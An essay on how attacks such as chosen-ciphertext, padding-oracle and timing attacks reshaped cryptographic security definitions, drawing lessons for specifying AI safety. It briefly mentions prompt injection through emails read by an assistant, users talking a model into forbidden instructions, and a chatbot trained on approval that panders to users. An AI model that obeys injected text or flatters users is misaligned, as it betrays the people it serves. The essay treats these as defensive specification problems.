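# How attacks should drive the revision of formal AI safety specifications

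## What a formal safety specification contains

A formal safety specification states what a system must do or must never do, precisely enough that people can agree on whether the system has broken it. It also states which attacker the system must withstand, the assumptions behind the claim, and how often the system may fail. Cryptographers have written specifications of this kind since 1982, and they have rewritten many of them after somebody found an attack that the existing definition did not cover. People who build, test and regulate AI systems now have a similar job. A reasonable requirement such as "The model must not help anyone make a weapon" still leaves open who is asking, how many attempts they get, what they know about the safeguards, and how much information counts as help.

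### Where the practice comes from

Before the early 1980s, a cipher was considered secure until someone broke it. People began to define first what a cipher should achieve with Goldwasser and Micali's (1982) *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) credits that work with turning cryptography from an art into a science, but acknowledges in a footnote that this simplifies the history and that no single paper deserves all the credit.

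Goldwasser and Micali were unhappy with the public-key ciphers of the day, such as RSA, which rest on a trapdoor function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can easily reverse. They compared this protection to a handkerchief over the face. It hides a stranger's identity, but people still recognise their own mother, and anyone can see the stranger's height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse in general may be easy to reverse for messages of a special form, such as English sentences, and it may leak facts about a message even when the full message can't be recovered. One of their examples raises a fixed number to the power x and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. They assumed that recovering x is difficult, but a quick test reveals whether x is even or odd.

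Their definition therefore covers every easily computed yes-or-no fact about the message. Suppose such a fact is true with probability p, where p is at least one half. An attacker who has learned nothing can always answer "true" and be right with probability p. The attacker has an advantage of ε if, after seeing the ciphertext, they can guess correctly with probability greater than p + ε. No cipher that only applies a trapdoor function meets this standard, because it always encrypts a message to the same ciphertext, which makes "the ciphertext is an even number" a fact about the message. Goldwasser and Micali instead added randomness to encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. They proved that their cipher meets the definition if it is hard to tell whether a number is a square modulo N without knowing the factors of N, which is an old problem in number theory.

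### The parts of a specification

A specification begins with syntax, the list of algorithms that make up the system, with their inputs and outputs. For encryption with a shared key, Bellare and Rogaway's course-notes chapter *Symmetric Encryption* lists three: one generates a key, one turns a key and a message into a ciphertext, and one turns a key and a ciphertext back into a message. The syntax doesn't require the ciphertext to hide anything. Rogaway insists on separating syntax from security and illustrates this with pseudorandom generators, functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that ought to look random. A function that ignores its input and outputs two hundred zeros is a terrible generator, but it fits the syntax. We have to define what a generator is before we can measure how good one is. Defining the syntax of an AI system takes some care, since "the system"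 may mean the model alone, or the model together with its filters, its tools and the staff who review suspicious accounts.

The next part of the specification states what the system must do when nobody attacks it. In encryption, decrypting a ciphertext with the right key must return the original message. Without this requirement, a cipher could meet the specification by replacing every message with zeros, which would leak nothing but leave the recipient unable to recover the message. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request gives no harmful answers but doesn't help its users.

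The property is the condition the system must keep. For encryption, it is not enough to require that attackers cannot find the key, because they may still recover the message some other way. Requiring that they cannot recover the message is also too weak, since they may still learn part of it. Bellare and Rogaway give the example of an investor who sends a broker one encrypted bit per stock, with 1 for "buy". The first bit reveals the decision on the first stock, and the sum of the bits reveals how many stocks the investor is buying. Because no list of forbidden leaks would be complete, they start instead from an ideal in which an angel carries the message from sender to receiver and the attacker sees nothing. A real cipher should come as close to this as it can, except that it is deliberately allowed to reveal the length of the message.

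The attacker model sets out what the attacker sees, controls and knows, and what resources the attacker has. Cryptographers agreed long ago to assume that the attacker knows the design and that only the key is secret. August Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble, and Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the reasoning to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. A content filter that works only while users do not know what it looks for violates this principle.

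Assumptions are whatever the specification or its proof takes as given. Some are mathematical, like the hardness of Goldwasser and Micali's problem about squares. Others concern the surroundings, as when Bellare and Rogaway suppose that the two parties already share a key the attacker has not seen, and leave the question of how they got it for later. Apart from the one-time pad, which needs a key as long as all the data it encrypts, no cipher has a security proof free of mathematical assumptions. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a university teaching handout, explains why they are hard to avoid. If P = NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then an attacker could find the key of any cipher that keeps no memory between messages. An unconditional security proof for such a cipher would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

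The last part is a numerical bound on the attacker's chance of success, since "the attacker never succeeds" is nearly always false. Early definitions were asymptotic. They required every polynomial-time attacker's chance of success to shrink faster than one over any polynomial as keys grow longer. Bellare and Rogaway popularised concrete bounds, which give the attacker's chance of success as a function of time and number of queries, and users decide how much is too much. A deployed AI model has a fixed size, much as a blockcipher like AES has a few fixed key sizes, so the concrete style looks like the better fit.

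### The chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers usually combine the property and the attacker model in a security game, a procedure in which an attacker interacts with the system and wins if a stated condition holds. Bellare and Rogaway describe the standard game for encryption. It starts with a random key and a coin toss, both hidden from the attacker. The attacker submits two messages, a left one and a right one, and receives the encryption of the left message if the coin came up heads and of the right message if it came up tails. The attacker can repeat this step, choosing each pair based on the ciphertexts received so far. The coin is tossed only once, so the ciphertexts all encrypt left messages or all encrypt right messages. At the end, the attacker guesses which side was encrypted and wins if the guess is correct.

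The two messages in a pair must have the same length. Encryption does not hide length, so an attacker who could submit a short message and a long one would win against every working cipher. Cryptographers call this a trivial win, and a definition has to exclude it.

Somebody who guesses at random is right half the time, so the score measures how far the attacker does better than that:

advantage = 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1

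Random guessing scores 0, being right three times in four scores 0.5, and being right every time scores 1. The same number comes out if one takes the probability that the attacker answers "right" when the right-hand messages were in use, and subtracts the probability of answering "right" when the left-hand ones were. With a fair coin, Pr[correct guess] is ½ · Pr["right" when right] + ½ · (1 − Pr["right" when left]). Doubling this and subtracting 1 leaves the difference. (Some texts, the teaching handout among them, skip the rescaling, so that their largest possible advantage is ½.)

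An attacker's advantage against an ordinary cipher is never zero. The attacker can pick a key at random, test it on a few encryptions, and guess randomly if the key is wrong. Against a 128-bit key, this gives an advantage of about 2⁻¹²⁸, which is too small to worry about.

An attacker needs only two queries to win this game against any deterministic cipher, meaning one that keeps no memory and always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key. The attacker picks two different messages of equal length, X and Y, and first queries the pair (X, Y). The second query is (Y, Y), which returns an encryption of Y however the coin fell. If the two ciphertexts match, the first also contained Y, because X and Y could not both decrypt correctly from the same ciphertext, and the attacker answers "right". If they differ, the first contained X, and the attacker answers "left". The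 attacker is correct every time, which gives an advantage of 1.

This attack works however strong the underlying cipher is, and it matters in practice. Bellare and Rogaway describe a missile command centre that sends only "fire" or "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext and then sees a missile take off can read every later message. Each encryption therefore needs fresh randomness or a new counter value. Even that may not be enough, since Bellare and Rogaway also break a scheme that uses a counter where the attacker can predict its value.

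The game looks artificial, but it is relevant to privacy because a cipher is secure in it exactly when the cipher has semantic security, the modern form of Goldwasser and Micali's idea. Semantic security means that whatever an attacker can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could work out about as well without the ciphertext.

A definition also helps people who are looking for attacks. Rogaway recalls that the US National Security Agency released an encryption method called dual counter mode, meant to provide both privacy and authenticity. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another team also broke it right away. Rogaway believes that the attackers had a definition of the goal in mind and the designers did not. That is plausible, but Rogaway had helped to write the definition, and the two breaks by themselves show only that the scheme was insecure.

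### What a proof by reduction shows

Proofs about such games are nearly always reductions. The cryptographer supposes that some attacker wins the game with a worthwhile advantage, then builds a program that uses this attacker as a subroutine to solve a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. If the problem is hard, no such attacker exists. Unlike testing, the proof covers every strategy within the rules of the game, including strategies nobody has thought of. It does not show that the problem is hard, that real attackers keep to the rules, or that the software matches the algorithms in the proof. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, add that the proof may contain a mistake, or that the program it builds may be so much slower than the attacker that the guarantee is meaningless for keys of practical size. They prefer to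 call such proofs "arguments" because the public takes "proof" to mean certainty.

ElGamal, a public-key cipher with a respectable proof of this kind, shows how the gaps matter. *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers found several attacks on ElGamal as the OpenPGP email standard uses it, even though the proof was correct. The standard could be read in incompatible ways, and attackers could exploit the mix of interpretations. Some implementations also leaked information as they ran, which an attacker could use to recover the decryption key.

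### Attacks inside and outside the model

An attack inside the threat model uses only the powers that the specification grants the attacker. If it succeeds beyond the stated bound, the system or its proof has failed. An attack outside the threat model uses a power or an observation that the specification left out, so it can succeed even if the proof is correct.

Safe ratings show the difference between attacks inside and outside the model. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, requires companies that keep small quantities of certain controlled drugs in a safe or steel cabinet to use one that resists 10 man-minutes of forced entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation, or an equivalent. If one burglar forces such a safe open in six minutes, the attack is inside the model and the rating was wrong. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes*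 (2011) has separate classes for safes that resist tools and safes that resist both tools and torches. If a burglar cuts open a tool-resistant safe with a torch, the attack is outside the model. The rating was accurate, but the owner needed a safe that also resists torches. The basic tool-resistant class covers only attacks on the door and front face, so an attack through the back is also outside the model.

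Real cases can be harder to sort. Koblitz and Menezes describe one involving Bluetooth pairing, the procedure by which two devices agree on a key. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof of security for one of its modes. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke that mode by altering messages in transit, which is a standard power to grant an attacker. The proof treated each exchanged value as a single object and assumed that the devices check all of it, but commercial devices checked only one of its two coordinates. The proof therefore applied to a slightly different protocol, and the error was in the description of the system, not in the model of the attacker.

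### Three things called a specification in AI safety

People in AI safety use the word "specification" for at least three kinds of text. The first is a mathematical definition in the cryptographic sense, such as a statement that an attacker who may send a thousand messages has less than a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining a forbidden output. The second is a behaviour specification, a document in which a developer describes in natural language how its model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The third is a threshold or claim in a company's safety framework, such as a promise to add safeguards once a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, or a claim that existing safeguards would stop a novice from getting that help.

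Safety engineers distinguish three jobs: choosing the specification, building a system to meet it, and verifying that the system does. Developers who train a chatbot to say what users approve of may get one that panders to users' opinions. That chatbot meets its specification, but the developers chose the wrong one. When a user talks a model into giving instructions that its written rules forbid, the rules may be good and the fault may lie in how developers built the model. AI differs most from cryptography in verification. Current methods cannot prove strong claims about how a frontier model behaves, so developers rely mostly on testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave.

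Cryptography's methods apply in full only to the mathematical definition, where one can write a game, exclude the trivial wins and compute an advantage. But even there, a reduction must rest on a well-studied hard problem, and it is not obvious what that problem would be for a language model.

Nobody can compute an attacker's advantage against a written behaviour specification until there is a fixed procedure for judging whether a reply breaks the rules. Its writers can still borrow from formal security work by stating which users they expect to be hostile and what those users can do, looking for ways to obey the text that defeat its purpose, and recording what each revision changed and why.

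Safe ratings are a better model than cipher specifications for the thresholds and claims in a safety framework. A safe's rating specifies the kind of attack and the working time, and is based on trials. A company that says its safeguards are robust could likewise state how skilled the testers were, how long they worked, what they knew about the defence and how often they succeeded. Anyone who later got through with less effort would refute the claim, while anyone who got through with a tool the testers didn't have would show that the claim was too narrow.

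## How attacks changed the definition of secure encryption

In the chosen-plaintext game, an attacker can collect encryptions of any messages they like but never sees how the recipient reacts to a ciphertext. Within a decade, cryptographers had written definitions that also gave the attacker access to decryption. Later they had to account for attackers who timed a computation or read keys out of memory chips. Some new definitions followed attacks, but cryptographers wrote down the strongest standard definition seven years before the attack that persuaded engineers to take it seriously.

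### Chosen plaintexts

Goldwasser and Micali had in mind the problems Lipton had pointed out in a scheme by Shamir, Rivest and Adleman for playing poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. Partial leaks matter a great deal in a card game, since it is spoiled if a player can tell even the suit or colour of a hidden card. Goldwasser and Micali were not responding to a break of RSA, which they said nobody knew how to break.

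The 1982 definition was awkward to use in proofs because it covered every easily computed fact about a message and every way of choosing messages. The blog essay *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013) recounts that by 1984 Goldwasser and Micali had found the simpler two-message game and proved that it gives the same security. No attack prompted this revision. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) describes the public-key version, in which the attacker needs no special access to encryption because anybody can encrypt with a public key.

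The game still left out attackers who alter a ciphertext, or make one up, and send it to the recipient. Anybody can do this, but engineers tended to think of a ciphertext as a sealed envelope and relied on it to prevent tampering. Shoup gives an example with plain RSA, which encrypts a number m as the remainder of mᵉ after division by n. Alice sends an encrypted bid to an auction that the lowest bidder wins. A competitor multiplies her ciphertext by (9/10)ᵉ, and the result decrypts to nine tenths of her bid (as long as she bids in multiples of ten). The competitor can submit this to undercut her without learning what she bid.

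ElGamal passes the chosen-plaintext game under a standard assumption, yet anybody can turn an ElGamal encryption of m into an encryption of m times a number of their choice. The definition itself therefore allowed this kind of tampering. Plain RSA's weakness to the same tampering would not have shown this, because plain RSA fails the game anyway.

### Decryption queries

The next step was to let the attacker request decryptions. Naor and Yung formalised this in 1990 in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*. In their game, the attacker first sends the recipient any ciphertexts they like and gets back the decryptions. After this access ends, the attacker names two messages, receives an encryption of one of them (the challenge), and guesses which it is. Cryptographers already knew this informally as the lunch-break or midnight attack, in which somebody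 uses the decryption machine while its owner is away, hoping to learn something that will help with later messages.

Naor and Yung could point to ciphers that met the old definition but failed the new one. One was a scheme by Blum and Goldwasser, with a proof that breaking it under a chosen-plaintext attack is as hard as factoring. The proof shows how anyone able to decrypt messages could use that ability to factor the key. An attacker with temporary access to the decryption machine can therefore follow the steps in the proof to factor the key and break the cipher.

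Their own cipher encrypts each message twice, under different keys, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both ciphertexts contain the same message without revealing anything else. The recipient checks the proof before decrypting and rejects the ciphertexts if the proof fails.

*Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (Rackoff and Simon 1992, presented in 1991) objected to the lunch-break limit, under which the attacker's decryption queries stop once the challenge ciphertext is issued. The paper called this an "artificial constraint", since attackers often learn about decryptions by behaving like honest users, and they can do that just as well after the message they care about has been sent. The limit had been convenient because, without it, an attacker can ask for the decryption of the challenge itself and win against any cipher. Rackoff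 and Simon considered two rules to exclude this trivial win. The first lets the attacker learn only the decryptions of messages that appear to come from the attacker. The second, which became standard, lets the attacker have anything decrypted except the exact challenge ciphertext.

Shoup uses an example about escrow to show the benefit of giving the attacker this much power. Suppose you leave a secret with a trusted third party, who should release it only to somebody with certain credentials. You encrypt the secret together with a description of those credentials and put the ciphertext in a public place. A cheat who submits your ciphertext unchanged must show the right credentials, and the definition guarantees that submitting any other ciphertext reveals nothing about your secret. The lunch-break definition doesn't guarantee this, because the cheat submits the altered ciphertext after seeing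 yours.

In *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, Dolev, Dwork and Naor required that an attacker who sees a ciphertext cannot produce a different one whose message is related to the original, which rules out the trick with the bids. Properly formulated, this requirement is equivalent to security against an attacker who can make decryption queries after seeing the challenge. Two groups with different concerns reached equivalent definitions, which is decent evidence that the definition captures something real. Koblitz and Menezes report that as late as 2009, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found discrepancies in this supposedly settled definition, over when and how to forbid decryption of the challenge.

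Dolev and colleagues also built the first cipher with a proof of security against this strong kind of attack. By Shoup's rough calculation, it would have turned one short message into gigabytes of ciphertext and needed trillions of operations on long numbers, so engineers had some reason not to use it.

### A million questions to a web server

In 1998 most secure web connections used SSL, in which the browser picked a random secret, encrypted it with the server's RSA key and sent it. Before encryption, the browser put the secret into a format called PKCS #1. The formatted message started with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and the secret. If the server decrypted a message and found a different format, it sent back an error.

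Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard*, showed that these errors were enough to recover the secret. The attacker records somebody else's ciphertext, multiplies it by sᵉ for a number s of their own choosing, and sends the result to the server. If the server accepts the format, the attacker knows that the product m · s starts with 00 and 02 after division by n. With k for the length of n in bytes and B for 2 to the power 8(k − 2), this means

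2B ≤ (m · s mod n) < 3B

Each acceptance narrows the possible range of m, roughly halving it for most of the attack. The attacker uses the earlier answers to choose each new s until only one possible value of m remains.

Bleichenbacher expected the attack to need about 2²⁰ ciphertexts, roughly a million, for a 1024-bit key, and Shoup reports that experiments took between 300,000 and two million. The number depends on details that nobody had thought of as security decisions. If the key's length in bits were one more than a multiple of eight, random blocks would pass the format check far more often, and about 2¹³ ciphertexts would be enough.

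SSL had a strong authentication step, but it came after the server had revealed whether a message was correctly formatted. The attacker could learn this one bit without completing the connection. Hiding the error message would not always have been enough to prevent this. A server that checks a signature only when the format is right takes longer to reject correctly formatted messages, so an attacker can get the same bit by timing the responses.

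Bleichenbacher's attack falls well inside the 1991 attacker model, which gives the attacker complete decryptions, while Bleichenbacher needed only yes-or-no answers. A cipher that met the 1991 definition would have withstood the attack. People had often treated weakness against chosen ciphertexts as theoretical, since no sensible server decrypts messages for strangers. But because the definition assumed an attacker with more access than seemed realistic, it covered a leak nobody had predicted.

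After the attack, the maintainers of PKCS #1 began to replace the old format with OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994. Shoup remarked that they probably should have done so long before. His criticism is fair, although OAEP's security argument relied on an idealised hash function that cannot exist, and the first practical cipher with a proof that did not need one appeared only in 1998. Shoup was one of that cipher's two inventors, so he had a stake in the argument.

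Koblitz and Menezes describe how Manger attacked even RSA with OAEP in 2001, by observing how long a server took to reject a ciphertext or which error it returned. The security game represents every rejection with the same symbol, but rejections from real servers differed in ways that an attacker could detect.

### Padding in TLS

Koblitz and Menezes describe several similar episodes in TLS, the successor to SSL. Once two parties share a key, TLS attaches an authentication tag to each message, pads the message to a whole number of blocks, and encrypts it with the CBC method, which starts each encryption from an initial block. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that attaching a tag and then encrypting with CBC is secure, and he assured readers that implementations at the time were safe. The proof left out the padding and assumed a fresh random initial block for every packet.

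Attackers later exploited both omissions. In 2002 Vaudenay showed that it is dangerous to let an attacker learn whether a message's padding is well formed, and the next year Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux applied this to TLS. Their attacker alters a recorded ciphertext, sends it on, and observes whether the recipient rejects it for bad padding or for a bad tag. The two cases may take different amounts of time even when the error messages are identical, and with enough observations the attacker recovers part of the message. In 2011 Duong and Rizzo exploited TLS 1.0's use of the last block of one ciphertext as the initial block of the next.

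In 2006, TLS 1.1 changed the decryption procedure so that a recipient who found bad padding would continue as if there were no padding, then reject the message when the tag failed. This left a timing difference that the designers thought was too small to exploit. In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton published a new definition that accounted for padding and proved that TLS 1.1 met it, but explicitly warned that the proof assumes all failures look alike. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining timing difference. They wrote that their attack did not contradict the earlier theorem but only limited its relevance to practice. Koblitz and Menezes read this as an admission that the theorem doesn't apply to practice.

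The 2011 paper specified what an implementation had to keep attackers from observing, so engineers could test for it. They could not have learned this from Krawczyk's proof. TLS 1.3 dropped CBC in 2018. Anyone who specifies an AI safeguard must similarly decide whether to let a refused user tell which filter refused them.

### Timing, faults and memory

All the games so far treat decryption as a function that takes an input and returns an output. Real computation also takes time, uses power and gives off radiation, as Rogaway pointed out in 2004. Kocher had shown in 1996 that timing alone can reveal a key. His attack is harder to carry out than the timing variant of Bleichenbacher's attack, because it measures differences as small as the time of a single multiplication in a much longer calculation.

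Attackers can also disturb a device while it works and study the faulty output. A defence against one kind of side-channel attack can make another kind easier. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of programmers who add dummy steps so that a 0 in the key takes as long to process as a 1. A fault during a dummy step does not change the output, so an attacker who can cause faults learns where the 0s are. In 2008, Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for a while after a computer loses power, and recovered disk-encryption keys from them.

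None of these attacks contradicts a proof. Cryptographers responded with leakage models, in which the attacker learns a limited amount about the key, say up to half its bits, and then plays the usual game. Such a model covers every method of measurement, including unknown ones, as long as the leak stays below the limit. Koblitz and Menezes call the approach "woefully inadequate". They argue that nobody can know that a device leaks less than half its key, because that depends on the hardware, the software and how close the attacker gets. Protocols built to tolerate leaks are also slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit. They conclude that formal models of side channels are hopeless and that engineers must rely on ad hoc countermeasures.

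Their objection to the limit is strong, but their general conclusion goes further than necessary. A security model can instead include one specific observation, such as the reason for a rejection, and engineers can check whether their system reveals it.

### Repeated nonces

Honest users can also break the rules of a security game. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) describes how such mistakes changed the definition of shared-key encryption. The 1997 version required fresh random bits for every message, but implementers often failed to supply good ones, and some followed wrong advice that a counter could replace the randomness CBC needs. Many also assumed that encryption would detect forgeries, which the definition did not require.

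Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and colleagues therefore changed the syntax of encryption. It became a deterministic algorithm that takes a key, a message, any accompanying data that needs authentication but not secrecy, and a nonce, which is a value, such as a counter, that the user never repeats under the same key. In the new game the attacker has to tell whether they face the real system or a fake one that returns random bits as encryptions and rejects every decryption request. The attacker may not repeat a nonce when asking for encryptions. They also may not ask for the decryption of a ciphertext the system has produced, because that would make winning trivial.

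The definition bars the attacker from repeating a nonce, but in practice the user has to prevent repeats. If a server uses a counter for its nonces and the counter returns to zero after a restart, nonces repeat under the same key and the security guarantee no longer holds. In counter mode, the key and nonce determine a stream of bits that the sender XORs with the message. Two messages encrypted under the same key and nonce share a stream, so an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel it out and learn how the messages differ.

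Misuse-resistant encryption aims to stay secure even when nonces repeat. Because the algorithm is deterministic, identical inputs produce identical ciphertexts, so the definition has to let the attacker notice an exact repeat. In 2016 Rogaway reported continuing disagreement about how to define such goals and how much overhead is needed to achieve them.

### Which came first

| Change | Order | What happened |
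|---|---|---|
| Hiding partial information (1982) | Mostly definition first | Lipton had found problems in encrypted poker, but nobody had broken RSA |
| Decryption queries before the challenge (1990) | Definition first | Cryptographers knew of such attacks on paper and in folklore |
| Decryption queries after the challenge (1991) | Definition ignored until an attack | The RSA standard moved to OAEP after 1998 |
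| Padding in the model of TLS (2011) | Attack first | The padding attack on TLS dates from 2003 |
| Leakage models (2000s) | Attack first | Kocher published the timing attack in 1996 |
| Nonces instead of random bits (2000–2006) | User error first | Implementers kept supplying poor randomness |

In half of these cases, the new definition came before the attack. This happened when the attacker's new power was access to an algorithm already listed in the syntax, because a cryptographer can go down that list and ask what happens if the attacker can run each one. Attacks came first when they relied on something the syntax doesn't include, such as a clock or a memory chip. They also came first for SSH, a protocol for remote login, and for approximate homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data with small errors.

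### The dispute over proofs

Koblitz and Menezes draw a harsher lesson from this history. They argue that a claimed proof gives users a false sense of security and discourages researchers from looking further. Their best example is Krawczyk's redesign of the key-agreement protocol MQV. Krawczyk left out a check on the other party's public key, which was there to stop a known attack, because the proof seemed not to need it. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack.

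Koblitz and Menezes also criticize Shoup's statement that a proof rules out all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined", replying that it has repeatedly turned out to be wrong. Shoup was writing about ciphers as mathematical objects, and he acknowledges in the same paper that most attacks on networked computers exploit bugs elsewhere. Still, someone running a server could easily have read the statement as a promise about the server. Koblitz and Menezes do see value in proofs, which impose discipline and let testers concentrate on whatever the theorem leaves open. They add Brian Snow's observation that attackers can read the theorem too and will concentrate on the same places.

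In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a reply to an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich (2006) argues that the fault lies in what people chose to prove. If a definition requires only that attackers cannot find the key, a "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged provably meets it. Goldreich also notes that unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks once seemed contrived but later harmed real systems. Since attackers act after the designer has finished, designers should assume a limit on attackers' computing power but nothing about their strategy.

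That advice works well against Bleichenbacher's attack but badly against Kocher's. An attacker who measures timing needs no more computing power than the model allowed, but uses an observation that the model left out. Neither side has good figures on whether proven schemes fail less often than unproven ones. Koblitz and Menezes list many proven schemes that failed, but don't say how many unproven ones did. Goldreich asserts that schemes based on intuition failed far more often, but gives no count.

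Rogaway keeps the proofs but gives up the idea, which the article attributes to Goldreich, that cryptographers discover definitions the way physicists discover particles. People choose them, and can choose them to suit practice. At IBM in the early 1990s, Rogaway and Bellare saw colleagues do theory with definitions and practical work without them, and set out to define the practical problems as well. One result concerned CBC-MAC, a widely used way of computing authentication tags. For q messages of m blocks each, with a blockcipher that works on n bits at a time, an attacker's chance of forging a tag exceeds the insecurity of the blockcipher by at most

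2m²q² / 2ⁿ

With AES and a billion one-kilobyte messages, that comes to about 2⁻⁵⁵. Engineers can use this number, but it doesn't account for timing or fault attacks.

Rogaway argues that a good definition also has to match what users will assume about the tool, because they will misuse anything that provides less than they expect. TLS 1.3 follows this approach by allowing only encryption that protects privacy and authenticity together, so engineers no longer have to combine the two themselves.

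## Writing down the property

Cryptographers dealt with repeated nonces by changing the inputs of the encryption algorithm, and then wrote a new security game to match. Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, recommends always settling the syntax first. The writer then states what the system does when nobody attacks it, states what counts as a violation, and excludes trivial wins. Finally, somebody has to check what the finished definition permits. A definition is wrong if it fails to model what its users need. Rogaway calls it sophistry to say that a definition can't be wrong because it is only a definition.

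### The order of work

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant whose user asks for a summary of unread mail. The model replies with a short program that fetches the mail, calls the model again to summarise it, and sends the summary to the user. On the second call, the model should treat the emails as text to summarise, even if one contains instructions.

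If the syntax gives the model only one block of text as input, nobody can state this requirement, because nothing marks where the user's request ends and the emails begin. Villa and colleagues therefore give the model two inputs, a prompt from the user and a context for everything else. However, the program in their own example puts the emails in the prompt. Rogaway says that cryptographers often neglect syntax, although it determines which security properties they can express.

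It also helps to start from the problem before choosing a technique. Garbled circuits, for example, let two parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing them to each other. Cryptographers wrote more than a thousand papers that used garbled circuits before Rogaway and two colleagues defined, in 2012, what garbling should achieve. The definition helped them make garbling much faster. They also found that the usual construction does not work against attackers who choose whom to corrupt as they go, although some papers had assumed that it did. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with content filters, because a developer who starts from a filter is likely to define safety as whatever the filter catches.

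An encryption scheme is correct only if decryption returns the original message every time. Correct behaviour for the email assistant can only be specified as a rate, such as a good summary in 98% of cases, and somebody has to decide what a good summary is.

The writer then has to decide what kind of thing can violate the property. *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) illustrates this choice with pseudorandom generators. The definition that proved useful in cryptography applies to a generator's distribution of outputs, even though a single string of 37 zeros looks less random than a jumbled string of the same length. It requires that no efficient attacker can tell the generator's outputs from truly random strings. Some AI properties also have to be judged over many outputs. A single rejected job application doesn't show that a screening model is biased, but a thousand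 decisions might. The property must also be about the right object, because a property of the training data may not hold for the trained model.

Rogaway prefers simple definitions that are generous in what they count as a successful attack over complicated ones that try to describe real use faithfully. For example, most cryptographers now consider a blockcipher broken if an attacker can tell it from a random permutation, even without learning anything about the key.

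Definitions that are generous to the attacker still have to exclude trivial wins, which can be surprisingly hard. Onion encryption, which the Tor anonymity network uses, wraps a message in one layer of encryption for each of several routers, and each router removes a layer. In the obvious security game, the attacker tries to tell the real system from a fake one that returns random bits. The attacker can always win by encrypting a message, passing the result through all the routers in order, and checking whether the message comes back. Any working onion encryption system returns the message, so this win doesn't reveal a weakness.

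Rogaway found that ruling out such wins by hand made the definition so complicated that it was hard to tell whether it was right. Rogaway and Zhang instead use the correctness condition to rule them out. If that condition and the earlier queries leave only one possible answer to a query, both the real and the fake system return a blank. This method needs an exact correctness condition, which language models don't have, so writers of AI specifications will mostly have to list the trivial wins themselves. For the email assistant, one trivial win is a message that leaves the company because a user told the assistant to forward it to an outsider.

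The writer can check the definition by inventing systems that meet it and asking whether anybody would want them. An assistant that leaks nothing but leaves the most important email out of every summary might meet the definition, depending on what the writer said about a good summary.

### A popular definition with five faults

Rogaway gives misuse-resistant encryption as an example of a definition that many people adopted before anyone checked it properly. Such encryption stays secure when nonces repeat, but it cannot output any ciphertext until it has read the whole message. If a scheme output its first bit earlier, an attacker could use the same nonce to encrypt two messages that differ only at the end, and the first bits would always match. The first bits of random outputs would match only half the time, so the attacker could tell the scheme's outputs from random ones. Having to read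 the whole message first is a problem for a device that can't hold a long message in memory, or for a video service that has to start sending a file before it has read all of it.

In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a definition for such cases. Rogaway calls it OAE1, for online authenticated encryption. They said that it gave security against repeated nonces and that schemes could meet it while encrypting a message from left to right. Under this definition, the message is cut into fixed-size blocks, and each ciphertext block can depend only on the message up to that point. An authentication tag follows the last block. Two years later, a dozen schemes were submitted to CAESAR, a competition for authenticated encryption, with claims of OAE1 security.

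In 2015 Rogaway and three colleagues described what was wrong with OAE1. When nonces repeat, it gives less privacy than people expected. If an attacker can choose the start of a message and the system appends a secret before encrypting, the attacker can recover the whole secret with a few queries. Rogaway concedes that this may be true of any online scheme, and does not consider it the worst fault.

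The other four faults concern what the definition describes. OAE1 ties the block size to the scheme, typically 64 or 128 bits, when it should depend on how much the user's device can store or how long the user can wait. It requires online encryption but in effect rules out online decryption, since the recipient must check the entire ciphertext before releasing any plaintext. It covers only messages whose length is a multiple of the block size. Finally, it compares schemes to an ideal object that is not the best a scheme could achieve, so a scheme can match it perfectly and still be worse than necessary.

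No new security game for the old syntax could have repaired all this, because that syntax encrypts a message in a single call and gives the user no way to mark where one segment ends and the next begins. The replacement, OAE2, splits encryption into three algorithms that start a message, encrypt the next segment and encrypt the last segment. It splits decryption in the same way. The user chooses the segments, which can have any length, and the scheme keeps a small internal state between them.

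In the ideal version, a random function encrypts each segment, and changing the nonce or any earlier segment gives a new, independent function. The last segment gets its own function so that nobody can pass off a shortened message as complete. If somebody alters a ciphertext segment, decryption fails for that segment and all later ones.

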